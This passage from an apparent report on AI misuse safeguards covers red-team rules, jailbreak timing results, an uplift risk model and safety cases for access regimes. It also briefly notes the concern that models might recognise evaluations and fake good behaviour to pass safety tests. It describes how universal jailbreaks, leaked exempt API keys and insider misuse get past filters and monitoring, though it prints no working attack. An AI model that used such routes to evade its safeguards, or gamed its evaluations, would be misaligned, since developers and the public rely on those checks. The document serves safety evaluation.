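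Testers also need at least as much freedom as the attacker. Under Clymer and colleagues' rules, they may:

- word requests however they like and split them into parts;
- attempt the requests in any order, starting with the easiest;
- use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget, including to buy jailbreaks that others have found;
- know everything about the safeguards that an attacker could learn.

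Letting the testers choose any order deliberately gives them an advantage over a real project, which needs its answers in a particular sequence. The developer may train its safeguards on the testers' requests only through its ordinary patching. Otherwise, the safeguards could get better at stopping these testers without getting better at stopping anyone else.

### Parts that need their own test

Even Clymer and colleagues do not test everything in one exercise. They measure the burden of bans in the separate evaluation described earlier, and patching may also need its own test. In their example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours using jailbreaks it has discovered. A novice who finds a universal jailbreak can use only about three answers a day, so the developer may fix the weakness before the novice has gained much from it. A tester with the same jailbreak could get through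 the whole list of requests in an afternoon, before any patch arrived, which would make patching look useless. The developer therefore runs the update after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

If testers rarely find a jailbreak, the developer will have little evidence about patching. Clymer and colleagues suggest editing each discovered jailbreak into several versions and giving each version to a different tester. One discovery then yields several observations of how quickly patching works, although they are not fully independent.

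A developer that tests parts of the regime separately still has to assess them together. It can reasonably use separate figures for bans and patching to adjust an end-to-end result, but not to replace it, because neither figure would reveal a login that avoids both safeguards.

### Realism and repeatability

The most realistic exercise is hard to repeat. It takes months, staff may become more alert afterwards, and testers who found a way in already know it, so a repeat needs new testers. If the new testers take twice as long to get in, the safeguards may have improved or the testers may be less skilled.

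A fixed set of attacks makes comparisons between models repeatable. OpenAI tests its models on prompts that attacking models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. On the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra 97.3%. Because the prompts were chosen for working on older models, this comparison exaggerates the difference that a new attacker would notice. OpenAI reduces a related problem by taking half of the prompts from an attacking model that it did not use in training.

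When a red team is small, its result depends heavily on who happens to be on it. In Anthropic's 2025 challenge, only four of the 339 people who passed the first question passed all eight. If Anthropic had picked five of those 339 at random, the chance of missing all four would have been 94%. With fifty people, it would still have been 53%. A developer therefore learns very little when five average testers fail to break its filter, which is a good reason to select testers by skill.

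The two methods work best together. Each year, a new team could attack the whole regime, and the developer could turn every path the team finds into an automatic test that runs before each release. The tests show whether old weaknesses have returned, while the team looks for ones that nobody has recorded.

### What banks and airports have learned

Banks have tested themselves in this way for more than a decade. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial institutions selected by the authorities to undergo such a test at least every three years.

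In threat-led penetration testing, specialists first study which criminals or states are likely to attack the bank and how they work. A red team then imitates them against the bank's live systems, for at least 12 weeks under the DORA rules. A small control team inside the bank supervises the test without telling the defenders about it. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that they can test the later defences too. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank agrees a plan to fix the problems they found.

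Team B's login in the invented exercise is a leg-up. Without it, the testers could spend the whole exercise on a strong first layer and leave the others untested. The financial rules also cover the testers' independence. Under DORA, a bank that uses its own staff as testers must bring in outsiders for every third test, and the largest banks may use only outsiders.

The published results are less impressive than the method. The Bank of England's summaries describe recurring weaknesses, including poor password practices, badly configured systems and staff who fall for deception. They don't report what share of banks the testers broke into or how long it took. TIBER-EU tests, by design, don't give a pass or fail. This encourages banks to be open with their supervisors, but it doesn't let outsiders judge whether banks have become harder to attack.

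Figures are available for US airports, though not for the banks. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons or explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for that failure rate is about 88% to 99%. In one case an alarm sounded, which a test of the detector alone would have counted as a success, but the officer who then searched the tester missed a fake explosive.

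The government reassigned the acting head of the screening agency and ordered more training. In 2017 the department's inspector general ran new covert tests and again found weaknesses in the screeners' performance, the equipment and the procedures. The failure rate was classified, but a source told ABC News that 80% was "in the ballpark". Outsiders can't be sure whether this was an improvement on the earlier 96%, because they don't know how many tests were run or whether the two rounds were equally difficult.

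Neither figure measures a terrorist's chance of success. A former head of the agency had told Congress that its testers knew the procedures exactly and could hide things better than the best terrorists. The tests also covered only the checkpoint, not the watch lists and police work that might stop an attacker earlier. Even so, failure rates this high are hard to explain by the testers' skill alone.

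### How long AI safeguards have held

The best-known early figures for AI come from a 2025 public challenge described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past a real-time filter. The four who answered all eight took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. After getting seven answers, each of them still needed at least three more hours to get the eighth.

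The average leaves out everyone who tried and failed. If we assume, only for illustration, that the other 335 people who passed the first question spent ten hours each, the total would be 3,550 hours for four successes, or nearly 900 hours per success. Participants were also told whether their answers were right, which a real attacker would not be.

The successful answers were also less detailed than those of an unfiltered model, averaging about 4.8 points across the eight questions compared with 7.0. Anthropic acknowledges that the gap may be largely because participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score. It also warns that the filter it deployed was smaller than the one tested and had a lower target for false positives.

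Newer figures come mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The table adds the two more recent results.

| Published | Model | What the testers obtained | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Earlier of two leading models | Universal jailbreak, biology | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Model released six months later | Universal jailbreak, biology | Over 7 hours |
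| May 2026 | OpenAI's newest chatbot | Hacking advice | About 6 hours |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Answers to single cyber questions | A few hours |

The May figure comes from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It probably refers to the institute's test of GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a universal jailbreak in that test worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied.

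These four times do not form a trend, because the subjects and the outcomes differ. The Fable 5 result is the hardest to compare. Anthropic expected its cyber filter to withstand top experts for several days, but the institute's testers got some prohibited answers within a few hours. They got these answers by asking single questions, and Anthropic had trained the filter mainly on longer tasks in which the model acts by itself. The early result is a bad sign, but it does not show that the filter fails on those longer tasks.

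The December report also shows that a single figure for a whole model can mislead. For one model, experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biology and ten minutes for another kind of misuse. The earlier model in the table took only ten minutes to jailbreak because its weakness was already public. A jailbreak that took seven hours to find could take ten minutes to reuse once somebody publishes it, so a developer should report both the time to discover a weakness and the time to reuse it. Automation may also shorten the discovery time. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

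All of these results concern filters and refusals. The times don't include getting through vetting or returning after a ban, and they don't show whether offline monitoring would have noticed the testers before they finished, so the regime may be stronger than the hours suggest. It may also be weaker, because the testers attacked the safeguards directly and had no need to look for a contractor's account or an exempt customer's key. The times also leave out the monitoring of a developer's own internal AI agents, where the evaluation group METR reported gaps at OpenAI in October 2026.

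According to Anthropic's 2025 report, the company pays outside firms to watch for leaked API keys, and in particular for markets in keys from organisations exempt from the filter. It considered misuse of exemptions unlikely. But if an exempt key sold for $500, an attacker could avoid the filter for that price, no matter how many hours the best red team had needed to defeat it.

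## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

Suppose a red team needs 300 hours to get useful answers out of a guarded model. Whether that is enough protection depends on how many people would try to do harm, how long they would persist, and how much the answers would improve their chances. Clymer and colleagues combine these quantities in an uplift model, which estimates the extra harm per year from releasing an AI assistant. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the uplift model as one of several ways to connect safeguard tests to decisions.

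### The inputs and the equations

The model compares three situations: the developer releases nothing, releases the assistant without safeguards, or releases it with safeguards.

| Symbol | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected number of attempts a year | Threat experts |
| *D* | Expected damage per successful attempt | Threat experts |
| *T*, with density *f*(*t*) | Time an attempter is willing to spend, and how common each length of time is | Threat experts |
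| *p*_none(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* without the assistant | Threat experts |
| *p*_pre(*t*) | The same chance with the unguarded assistant | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| *Q* | Harmful requests a novice makes per week with the unguarded assistant | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests | The red team, including time lost to bans |
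| *p*_post(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with the guarded assistant | Calculated from the others |

An attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular method. The expected harm per year without the assistant is

*R*_none = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*_none(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The integral covers all times from zero upwards. It gives the average chance of success, with each length of attempt weighted by how common it is. The expected harm with the guarded assistant, and the uplift *U*, are

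*R*_post = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*_post(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*U* = *R*_post − *R*_none.

The remaining equation connects the red team's result to the chance of success:

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*).

A person who makes requests at a rate *Q* needs a time *r*/*Q* to make *r* requests of the unguarded assistant. With safeguards, the same requests take *E*(*r*) longer, and the person's chance of success is the same. For example, at ten requests a week, 180 requests take 18 weeks. If evading the safeguards takes another eight weeks, a person has the same chance of success after 26 weeks with the guarded assistant as after 18 weeks with the unguarded one.

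The equation for *R*_none above is a corrected version of the one Clymer and colleagues printed, which has *p*_pre where, by their definitions, it should have *p*_none. As printed, the equation would subtract the risk of the unguarded assistant, so any safeguard that slowed people down would make the uplift negative.

### Ten attempts a year

In a hypothetical example, ten people a year make an attempt. Half of them give up after 4 weeks and half after 26. The safeguards add 8 weeks to the time each of them needs.

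| | Chance of success, 4 weeks | Chance of success, 26 weeks | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Unguarded assistant | 1% | 5% | 0.30 |
| Guarded assistant | 0 | 3% | 0.15 |

The last column is five times the first percentage plus five times the second. Releasing the guarded assistant adds 0.10 successes a year, or one every ten years, while the unguarded one would add 0.25. Multiplying these figures by *D* gives the added damage per year. At $1 billion per success, the guarded assistant would add $100 million a year. With the misprinted equation, the uplift would be 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15, which would wrongly imply that the release prevents attacks.

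Now let one attempter in ten reach a route without safeguards, such as an unfiltered contractor platform. Expected successes become

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.165,

and the uplift rises from 0.10 to 0.115. The increase is small because these safeguards are fairly weak anyway. If the developer strengthened them until the guarded assistant was no help at all, the expected number would fall to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.075. All of the remaining uplift, 0.025, would come from the open route.

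The average evasion time is not enough for this calculation. Suppose half of the attempters evade the safeguards immediately and the others need 16 weeks, so the average is still eight weeks. Suppose also that ten weeks with the unguarded assistant give a 2% chance of success. The average chance is then 0.5% for the short attempts and 3.5% for the long ones, and the expected number of successes rises from 0.15 to 0.20. Clymer and colleagues avoid this error by keeping a separate curve for each tester and combining the curves into a distribution.

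The equation can underestimate risk when safeguards are very strong. If evasion took 25 weeks, the equation would count only one week's work for someone who spends 26 weeks on an attempt, probably giving them less than the 1% chance of success they would have had without the assistant. A sensible attacker would stop trying to use the assistant, so an evaluator can use whichever of *p*_post and *p*_none is larger.

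### When the safeguards suddenly fail

A risk estimate calculated before release can become outdated as soon as somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by starting attempts to cause harm at random times, making the safeguards fail on a chosen date, and tracking how the annual rate of harm changes. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, so they conclude that correcting a dangerous deployment within one month would be fast enough.

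The delay arises because an attempt takes time even with a fully cooperative assistant. The invented case illustrates this if we assume that successes occur at the end of an attempt and that the chance of success rises steadily between the values already given.

| Weeks since the safeguards failed | Expected successes, as an annual rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 18 | 0.20 |
| 22 | 0.25 |
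| 26 | 0.30 |

The short attempts produce the early rise. The long attempts don't add to it for 18 weeks, because the people finishing them in that period had already spent their eight weeks on evasion before the failure. If the developer's limit were 0.25, the developer would have 22 weeks to act. If the limit were 0.18, the short attempts alone would push the risk past it in under three weeks, and a response that took a month would be too late. For a harm that takes only days, such as some cyberattacks, there might be no useful delay.

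The month also starts only when the developer identifies the danger, but the simulated three months start when the jailbreak appears. That leaves the developer about two months to identify the danger. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its contractor platforms had no working filters.

The simulation makes three assumptions of its own. The first is that after the failure, the assistant behaves exactly like the unguarded one. The second is that a person's progress depends only on how far they have already got and which assistant they have. The third is that the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts, which is doubtful if the jailbreak makes the news.

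The published pseudocode also seems to count a person's earlier progress twice. It converts that progress into an equivalent time with the unguarded assistant, calculates the person's total chance of success from there, and then adds the earlier progress again. In the invented case, someone with a 2% chance before the failure and eight weeks left should reach 3%, but the pseudocode would give 5%. This error exaggerates the risk, so if the three-month figure came from the same formula, the true delay with those settings would be longer.

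### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say some are false, but that a developer can make them all conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

1. Novices can cause large-scale harm by this method only if they spend at least two weeks on it.
2. A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
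4. The assistant affects risk only by changing the time an attempt requires.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with the unguarded assistant.
6. Novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

Independence between attempts is the assumption least likely to hold for an access regime. Correlated attempts don't change the expected number of successes if each attempt's chance is right, but they make the red team's estimate of that chance unreliable. Testers who work separately measure how long each person needs to find a way in, but in practice one person may find it and sell it to others. If the one attempter in ten who reaches the open route sells access to the other nine, expected successes rise from 0.165 to 0.30. The resellers and stolen keys described earlier show that such a market exists. A cautious developer could use the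 time needed to buy access instead of the time needed to find it.

Measuring an attack only in hours also leaves out money and the risk of arrest. An attacker can buy a key in minutes, even if the price would put most novices off. An identity check may persuade some people not to try, for fear of arrest. That effect belongs in *a*, the number of attempts, and no red team can measure it.

The assistant can also directly raise *a*, by attracting people who would never have tried, and *D*, by making each attack more damaging. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) separately estimated the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per attack in nine cyberattack scenarios. They found that all four contributed to the added risk and none was dominant. A risk estimate that keeps *a* and *D* fixed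 could therefore miss much of the increase in cybercrime.

Finally, the model covers only novices. Estimating the risk from professionals with an exemption requires separate curves, because they are more likely to succeed without the assistant, need fewer answers from it and may know which requests look normal.

### Adding vetting and insiders

The natural extension is to run the same calculation for each group of attackers and add up the results:

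*R* = *D* × Σ *a*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ is the number of attempts a year from group *i* and *s*ᵢ is its average chance of success. If damage differs between groups, each needs its own *D*.

In the invented case, the average chance is 0.5% without the assistant, 1.5% with the guarded version and 3% with the unguarded version. Suppose two of the ten attempters apply for an exemption and reviewers admit 10% of such applicants. That is the upper limit an evaluator could claim after reviewers refused all 30 test applications. Suppose also that the programme has 10,000 approved users and that two of them a year turn to serious misuse, which is the middle starting belief in the section on insiders.

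| Group | Attempts a year | Average chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempters who face the safeguards | 9.8 | 1.5% | 0.147 |
| Dishonest applicants whom reviewers admit | 0.2 | 3% | 0.006 |
| Approved users who turn to misuse | 2 | 3% | 0.060 |
| Total | 12 | | 0.213 |

Without the assistant, the same 12 attempts would produce 0.06 successes, so the uplift is 0.153. Approved users who turn to misuse contribute ten times as much to the total as dishonest applicants, so improving the vetting would barely change it.

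The figure for approved users is also the least certain. After 2,000 user-years without an observed case, estimates still ranged from about 0.2 to 11 cases per 10,000 users a year, which would mean 0.006 to 0.33 expected successes. The top of that range exceeds the risk from everyone else combined. A developer with these figures would learn more from planting misuse in exempt accounts than from another month of attacks on its public filter.

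Monitoring reduces the estimate for the exempt groups in proportion to the share of misusers it stops. If it stops 34% of them before they succeed, as in the invented example of 200 planted cases, the groups' combined estimate falls from 0.066 to about 0.044. For people who face the safeguards, the red team's time already includes the effect of bans, so subtracting that effect separately would count it twice. A rate limit affects the estimate through *Q* when it allows a person fewer requests than they could use.

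In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift (2026)*, a study of biology assistants, the provider's own blocking improved the separation of harmful from harmless requests by 55.3 points, while two controls added downstream changed it by −4.3 and 0 points. A developer that looked only at the final outcome might have credited the added controls with the improvement. The study recommends evaluating the whole access path that users face.

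### Where the success rates come from

The chances of success are hard to measure because evaluators can't let volunteers attempt the real harm. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues propose experiments on safe substitute tasks with at least three conditions: people using ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. They note that red-team reports rarely include a group working without the model, which is needed to calculate the uplift.

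Vaccaro and colleagues' main measure is performance with AI divided by performance without it. This ratio can mislead when the starting chance of success is tiny. In the invented case, the unguarded assistant raises the short attempters' chance from zero to 1%, an infinite ratio, and the long attempters' chance from 1% to 5%, a ratio of five. But the long attempters account for four-fifths of the added successes. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given someone a new ability. That is a sensible use of the ratio, but the difference between the two chances matters more for estimating harm.

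In 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial of this kind with 24 people who had science backgrounds but no biology experience. It divided them into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only the internet, one had an unguarded model, and one had a guarded model plus a jailbreak that an expert had found. This last condition, which Anthropic added, is the most important one for evaluating an access regime. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, while the jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group.

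This suggests that a jailbreak can damage the answers enough to remove their value, a benefit that a count of hours would not measure. The evidence is weak, though, because a substantial difference can go undetected in groups of eight. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing whether two groups are equivalent instead of inferring it from the absence of a significant difference. The trial also graded written plans, and a good plan may still fail in the laboratory.

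Measuring the rates in the invented case directly would take far more people. To distinguish a 1% chance of success from a 5% chance with 80% power, an experiment needs about 280 people in each group, each working for half a year. Evaluators will therefore have to rely on expert judgement for most of the curve.

They also have to decide what "without the assistant" means. Anthropic's 2025 report measured harm against a world where attackers had the tools of 2023. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* instead distinguished the risk Anthropic's systems add, given the risk from other developers' systems, from the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Suppose a rival's open model already gave the long attempters a 2% chance of success. Expected successes without the assistant would rise from 0.05 to 0.10, and the guarded assistant's uplift would halve from 0.10 to 0.05, although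 its safeguards had not changed. If every developer counted only the risk it added to that of its rivals' systems, each could report a small uplift while the total risk kept growing, so a developer should publish both comparisons.

### Cyber models from 2025 and 2026

The most developed estimates concern cyberattacks, where there are past incidents to count. Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The researchers used AI-simulated experts to cover more scenarios, then drew thousands of random combinations from the estimates to obtain a range for the total risk.

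The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. In the uplift model those quantities are *a* and *D*, which no test of an access regime measures. The simulated experts agreed fairly closely with the humans on probabilities, but their estimates of the quantities often implied much less added risk. Relying only on simulated experts could make an AI model look safer than human experts think it is.

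Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, come closer to modelling an access regime. They multiply the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, then scale the result by an exposure factor that is 1 for a public API:

exposure = access × capability × throughput × missed detection + leakage.

Access is the share of attackers who gain access to the model, so vetting reduces it. Capability is how much of the model's ability they can use after filters and refusals. Throughput depends on rate limits, and missed detection depends on monitoring. Leakage covers ways around all of these controls, including insiders and theft. The values of these factors differ greatly by type of attacker.

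| Form of release | Low-skilled attackers | Organised ransomware groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Public API | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| API with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Vetted access | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 |

Anterola and colleagues assume that almost no amateurs would pass the identity checks, but that states could easily pose as legitimate customers. The row for safety filters looks odd, since skilled attackers should be better at getting past them. A possible explanation is that a phishing email looks more innocent than a chain of exploits.

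For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they estimate that public access would add about $68 billion a year to a worldwide cybercrime cost of $500 billion. Keeping the addition below $1 billion would require an exposure of about 1.5%. A vetted tier that admitted 5% of attackers, left the model's abilities intact, halved what each could send and missed half of the misuse would have an exposure of

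0.05 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25%.

It would meet the target until leakage exceeded 0.25 percentage points. Multiplying the factors also assumes that they fail independently, but a stolen exempt login could defeat three of them at once.

The dollar figures are much less certain than the formula. The $500 billion figure comes from an earlier survey with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure values themselves, without published data, and describe them as targets for audits. They took a 60% success rate for ransomware groups from a simulated network attack that Mythos Preview completed in six of ten runs. Multiplying their estimates for the separate stages of such an attack gives 8.4%, and they do not resolve the discrepancy.

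Some choices in the estimate exaggerate the danger, such as leaving out AI's benefits to defenders. Others understate it, such as counting only the additional attacks that AI makes possible and leaving out any help AI gives existing attackers. Based on the same figures, raising the success rate of existing ransomware attacks on large companies from 50% to 60% would add $20 billion a year to the estimate.

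For biology, they decline to give a number. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has observed how many people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm a successful one does. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) likewise said that uncertain data and the practical skill involved in laboratory work make it hard to set a credible baseline.

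### Whether to publish a number

Anthropic rejected this kind of calculation in 2025. It wrote that confident quantitative statements about catastrophic harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were "not currently feasible", because no solid real-world statistics supported them. It instead adopted a qualitative standard, which was to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone obtain such a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way.

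In the same report, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than 10–20% of days. At those rates, a 26-week attempt would include between 18 and 36 such days. An attacker who got three answers on each of them could collect roughly 55 to 110 answers, and Anthropic thought a weapons project would need dozens. The attacker would have to find each jailbreak in time, and the answers might be poor. Even so, a patient attacker might be able to save their questions for the days when the safeguards fail, a possibility that the phrase "significant obstacles" obscures.

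Clymer and colleagues say their model is a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that "an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model at all". They warn against trusting a safety argument that depends heavily on the model's details, and say that combining many cautious assumptions could produce false alarms and burden developers needlessly. Murray and colleagues advise against using their own exact figures for decisions yet, but add that publishing figures lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

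Verbal ratings have their own weaknesses. When Anthropic raised its rating of the February biological risk to "low", readers could not tell whether the change meant 10% more risk or ten times more. The August report gave offensive cyber no formal rating, as the security blog rud.is (2026) points out, even though offensive cyber influenced much of the rest of the report.

Anthropic is right about absolute figures for biology. If experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100 for the number of attempts and 10 for the damage, their estimates of expected harm can differ by a factor of 1,000, and almost any limit will fall within that range. But many decisions about an access regime need only a comparison. In the invented case, the safeguards remove 60% of the unguarded assistant's uplift, and closing the open route removes about 13% of what remains. Neither percentage depends on *a* or *D*, provided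 that the change being compared does not affect them. A developer can use such comparisons to decide which weakness to fix first, long before it can defend an estimate of total harm.

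## Arguing that the whole regime is safe enough

A developer can use comparisons to decide which weakness to fix first, but it also has to decide whether to offer the model at all. By then it may have a red-team report, results from fictitious applications, timings from revocation drills and a risk estimate, produced by different teams on different dates. An assurance case combines this evidence into one argument that other people can check. It states a claim, explains why certain facts would make the claim true, and attaches the evidence for those facts. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

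Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Offshore oil companies had to write them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Carmakers, hospitals and the owners of high-rise buildings now use them too. With safety cases, the authorities set a goal and each operator argues that its own plant meets it. This approach suits AI access regimes, which differ between companies and change every few months.

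Under the British defence ministry's definition, a safety case must provide a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case for a model used in the public app therefore does not cover the same model on a contractor platform.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers often draw the case as a diagram, using one of two notations. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and the London consultancy Adelard developed Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

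| Part of the case | GSN | CAE | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer asserts | Goal | Claim | Every route to the model passes through the filter |
| Why the support is enough | Strategy | Argument | The list of routes is complete, and a test on each one shows the filter working |
| What someone observed | Solution | Evidence | The log of marked requests for 1 December |
| Where the assertion applies | Context or assumption | Wording of the claim, or a further claim | Models on offer in December 2026 |

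Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has separate symbols for context and assumptions, so readers can quickly see which models and dates a safety case covers. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) gives more prominence to the argument, the part that authors most often leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case written in CAE for putting evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument linking the two.

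The omission matters because accurate evidence can fail to support a claim. In the table's example, the log might correctly show that the filter blocked every marked phrase, but the claim would still be unsupported if the list of routes was incomplete, or if a separate rule blocked the phrase while the classifier was off. A reviewer can check these conditions if the argument states them.

### The published claim tree

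The safety case by Clymer and colleagues defends the claim that an AI assistant does not raise one class of risk above a threshold. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can add that much risk by one pathway only, which is helping novices with a particular kind of attack.
- While the safeguards operate and the developer follows its response policies, risk from that pathway stays below the threshold.
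- The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is on offer.

The middle claim branches further. The table lists the eleven claims at the ends of the branches.

| Claim | Support | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Only one pathway can exceed the threshold | Experts' reading of capability tests | Tests and judgement |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Written policy | Promise |
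| The test requests represent what novices would ask | Expert assessment | Judgement |
| The tested safeguards are a cautious stand-in for the deployed ones | Patching schedules, and experts' view of how many answers a novice can use in a day | Records and judgement |
| The testers are at least as capable and motivated as novices | Rules on hiring, pay and access | Records |
| The model behaves in deployment as it did in the tests | Reasons why it would not behave differently | Judgement |
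| The estimate does not exaggerate the time that bans cost | A red team's attempts to return, adjusted for illegal methods | Tests and judgement |
| The uplift model does not understate current risk | Expert assessment | Judgement |
| The model does not understate risk after a sudden failure | Expert assessment | Judgement |
| Estimated risk is below the threshold | Red-team results entered into the uplift model | Tests and calculation |
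| The safeguards stay in place | Written policy, and the view that no outsider is likely to remove them | Promise and judgement |

Expert judgement supports eight of the eleven claims. Some reliance on it is unavoidable, since no experiment can establish what future novices will ask. The published example uses "expert assessment" as a placeholder, but in a real case the developer should record who the experts were, what they had seen, how much they disagreed and what would change their minds.

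The support given here for the tenth claim differs from that of Clymer and colleagues, who write that the claim follows from the definition of the threshold. The definition establishes only what counts as too much risk, so the calculation is needed to show that the estimate is below the threshold.

In 2025 Clymer and colleagues argued that models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its analysis that models might recognise evaluations more often than it believed, so anyone reusing the 2025 case would have to argue this point again.

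A long chain of claims also needs more confidence in each claim than readers might expect. If each of the eleven has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are true is

0.95¹¹ = 57%.

If the claims are not independent, the probability that all of them are true could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. One false claim would not necessarily make the assistant dangerous, because cautious assumptions elsewhere may compensate. Still, a reader who is fairly confident in each claim should be much less confident that the whole argument holds.

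The method is harder to apply to cybersecurity, where no set of test requests can cover all the ways to do harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work. If testers cannot get the model to do those, they probably cannot get it to do the rest. This evidence is no use for an exempt customer, because the exemption allows many of those tasks.

### A case for a trusted-access programme

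Suppose a developer wants to give 10,000 approved security professionals a model with loosened cyber filters. The developer claims that people with this access will carry out, in total, an average of fewer than 0.1 successful serious attacks a year, or fewer than one every ten years. The figure includes attacks they could have carried out without the model, which makes the claim more cautious.

The published tree has no exempt users and only one route, so this programme needs at least four more claims.

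| Claim | Evidence | A defeater | Event that reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring covers every route to the exempt model | Inventory checked against keys and contracts; daily marked requests | One setting turns off both blocking and logging on a route missing from the list | A new vendor, model or setting |
| Dishonest users rarely get in or finish an attack | Invented applications; planted misuse in exempt accounts | A customer's administrator adds people whom nobody has checked | A confirmed case of misuse |
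| Credentials stay with their holders | Failed attempts to take over volunteers' accounts; test keys | Someone copies an API key that works without the passkey | A leaked key |
| Revocation ends access on every route | Unannounced drills; requests sent every minute until they fail | A cloud reseller honours an approval that the developer has withdrawn | A new reseller |

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the link between them. Suppose an auditor finds an exempt API key on a route without monitoring. This is a rebutting defeater, because it shows that the first claim is false. If the testers sent their marked requests from accounts with special settings, the evidence is unreliable, which is an undermining defeater. If a separate rule blocked the marked phrase, the log is accurate but does not show that the classifier works. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater,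 and reviewers can easily overlook it because every record in the file is correct.

The developer has three honest responses to a defeater: find evidence that the problem does not arise, change the system so that it cannot arise, or leave the doubt in the case and have a named person accept it. For the copied API key, the developer could make exempt keys expire within an hour and work only from the customer's own network, then test both limits with a key of its own. A customer could still lend a colleague a computer that was already signed in, and someone would have to decide whether that doubt was small enough to accept.

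The second claim is deliberately worded so that a developer can test it. The developer can measure how often reviewers admit a malicious applicant, and how often monitoring stops a planted misuser in time. The claim "Approved users do not intend harm" would be untestable, because no test can establish what 10,000 people intend.

The figures from the previous section show whether such evidence would be enough. Approved users who turn to misuse were expected to succeed between 0.006 and 0.33 times a year, with a middle estimate of 0.06. Dishonest applicants added 0.006. The middle estimate meets the limit of 0.1 even without monitoring. At the top of the range, monitoring would have to stop about 70% of misusers before they succeeded, but in the earlier example the developer dealt properly with only 34% of planted cases.

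The developer could therefore defend the claim only to someone who accepted the middle estimate. To satisfy a pessimist, it could raise the 34% to 70%, or start with about 4,500 users instead of 10,000 and expand as the record grew.

Even if all four claims are true, the top claim may be false, because a stolen exempt login can get past several controls at once. The case therefore needs a fifth claim, that no likely single cause defeats the controls together. End-to-end exercises that start from an exempt login are the best evidence for it. The claim's most obvious defeater is a cause the exercises never included.

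### Anthropic's case of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic applied them as a precaution, as it had not established that the model needed them. Its report that month on the deployment safeguards argues, mostly in qualitative terms, that they were good enough.

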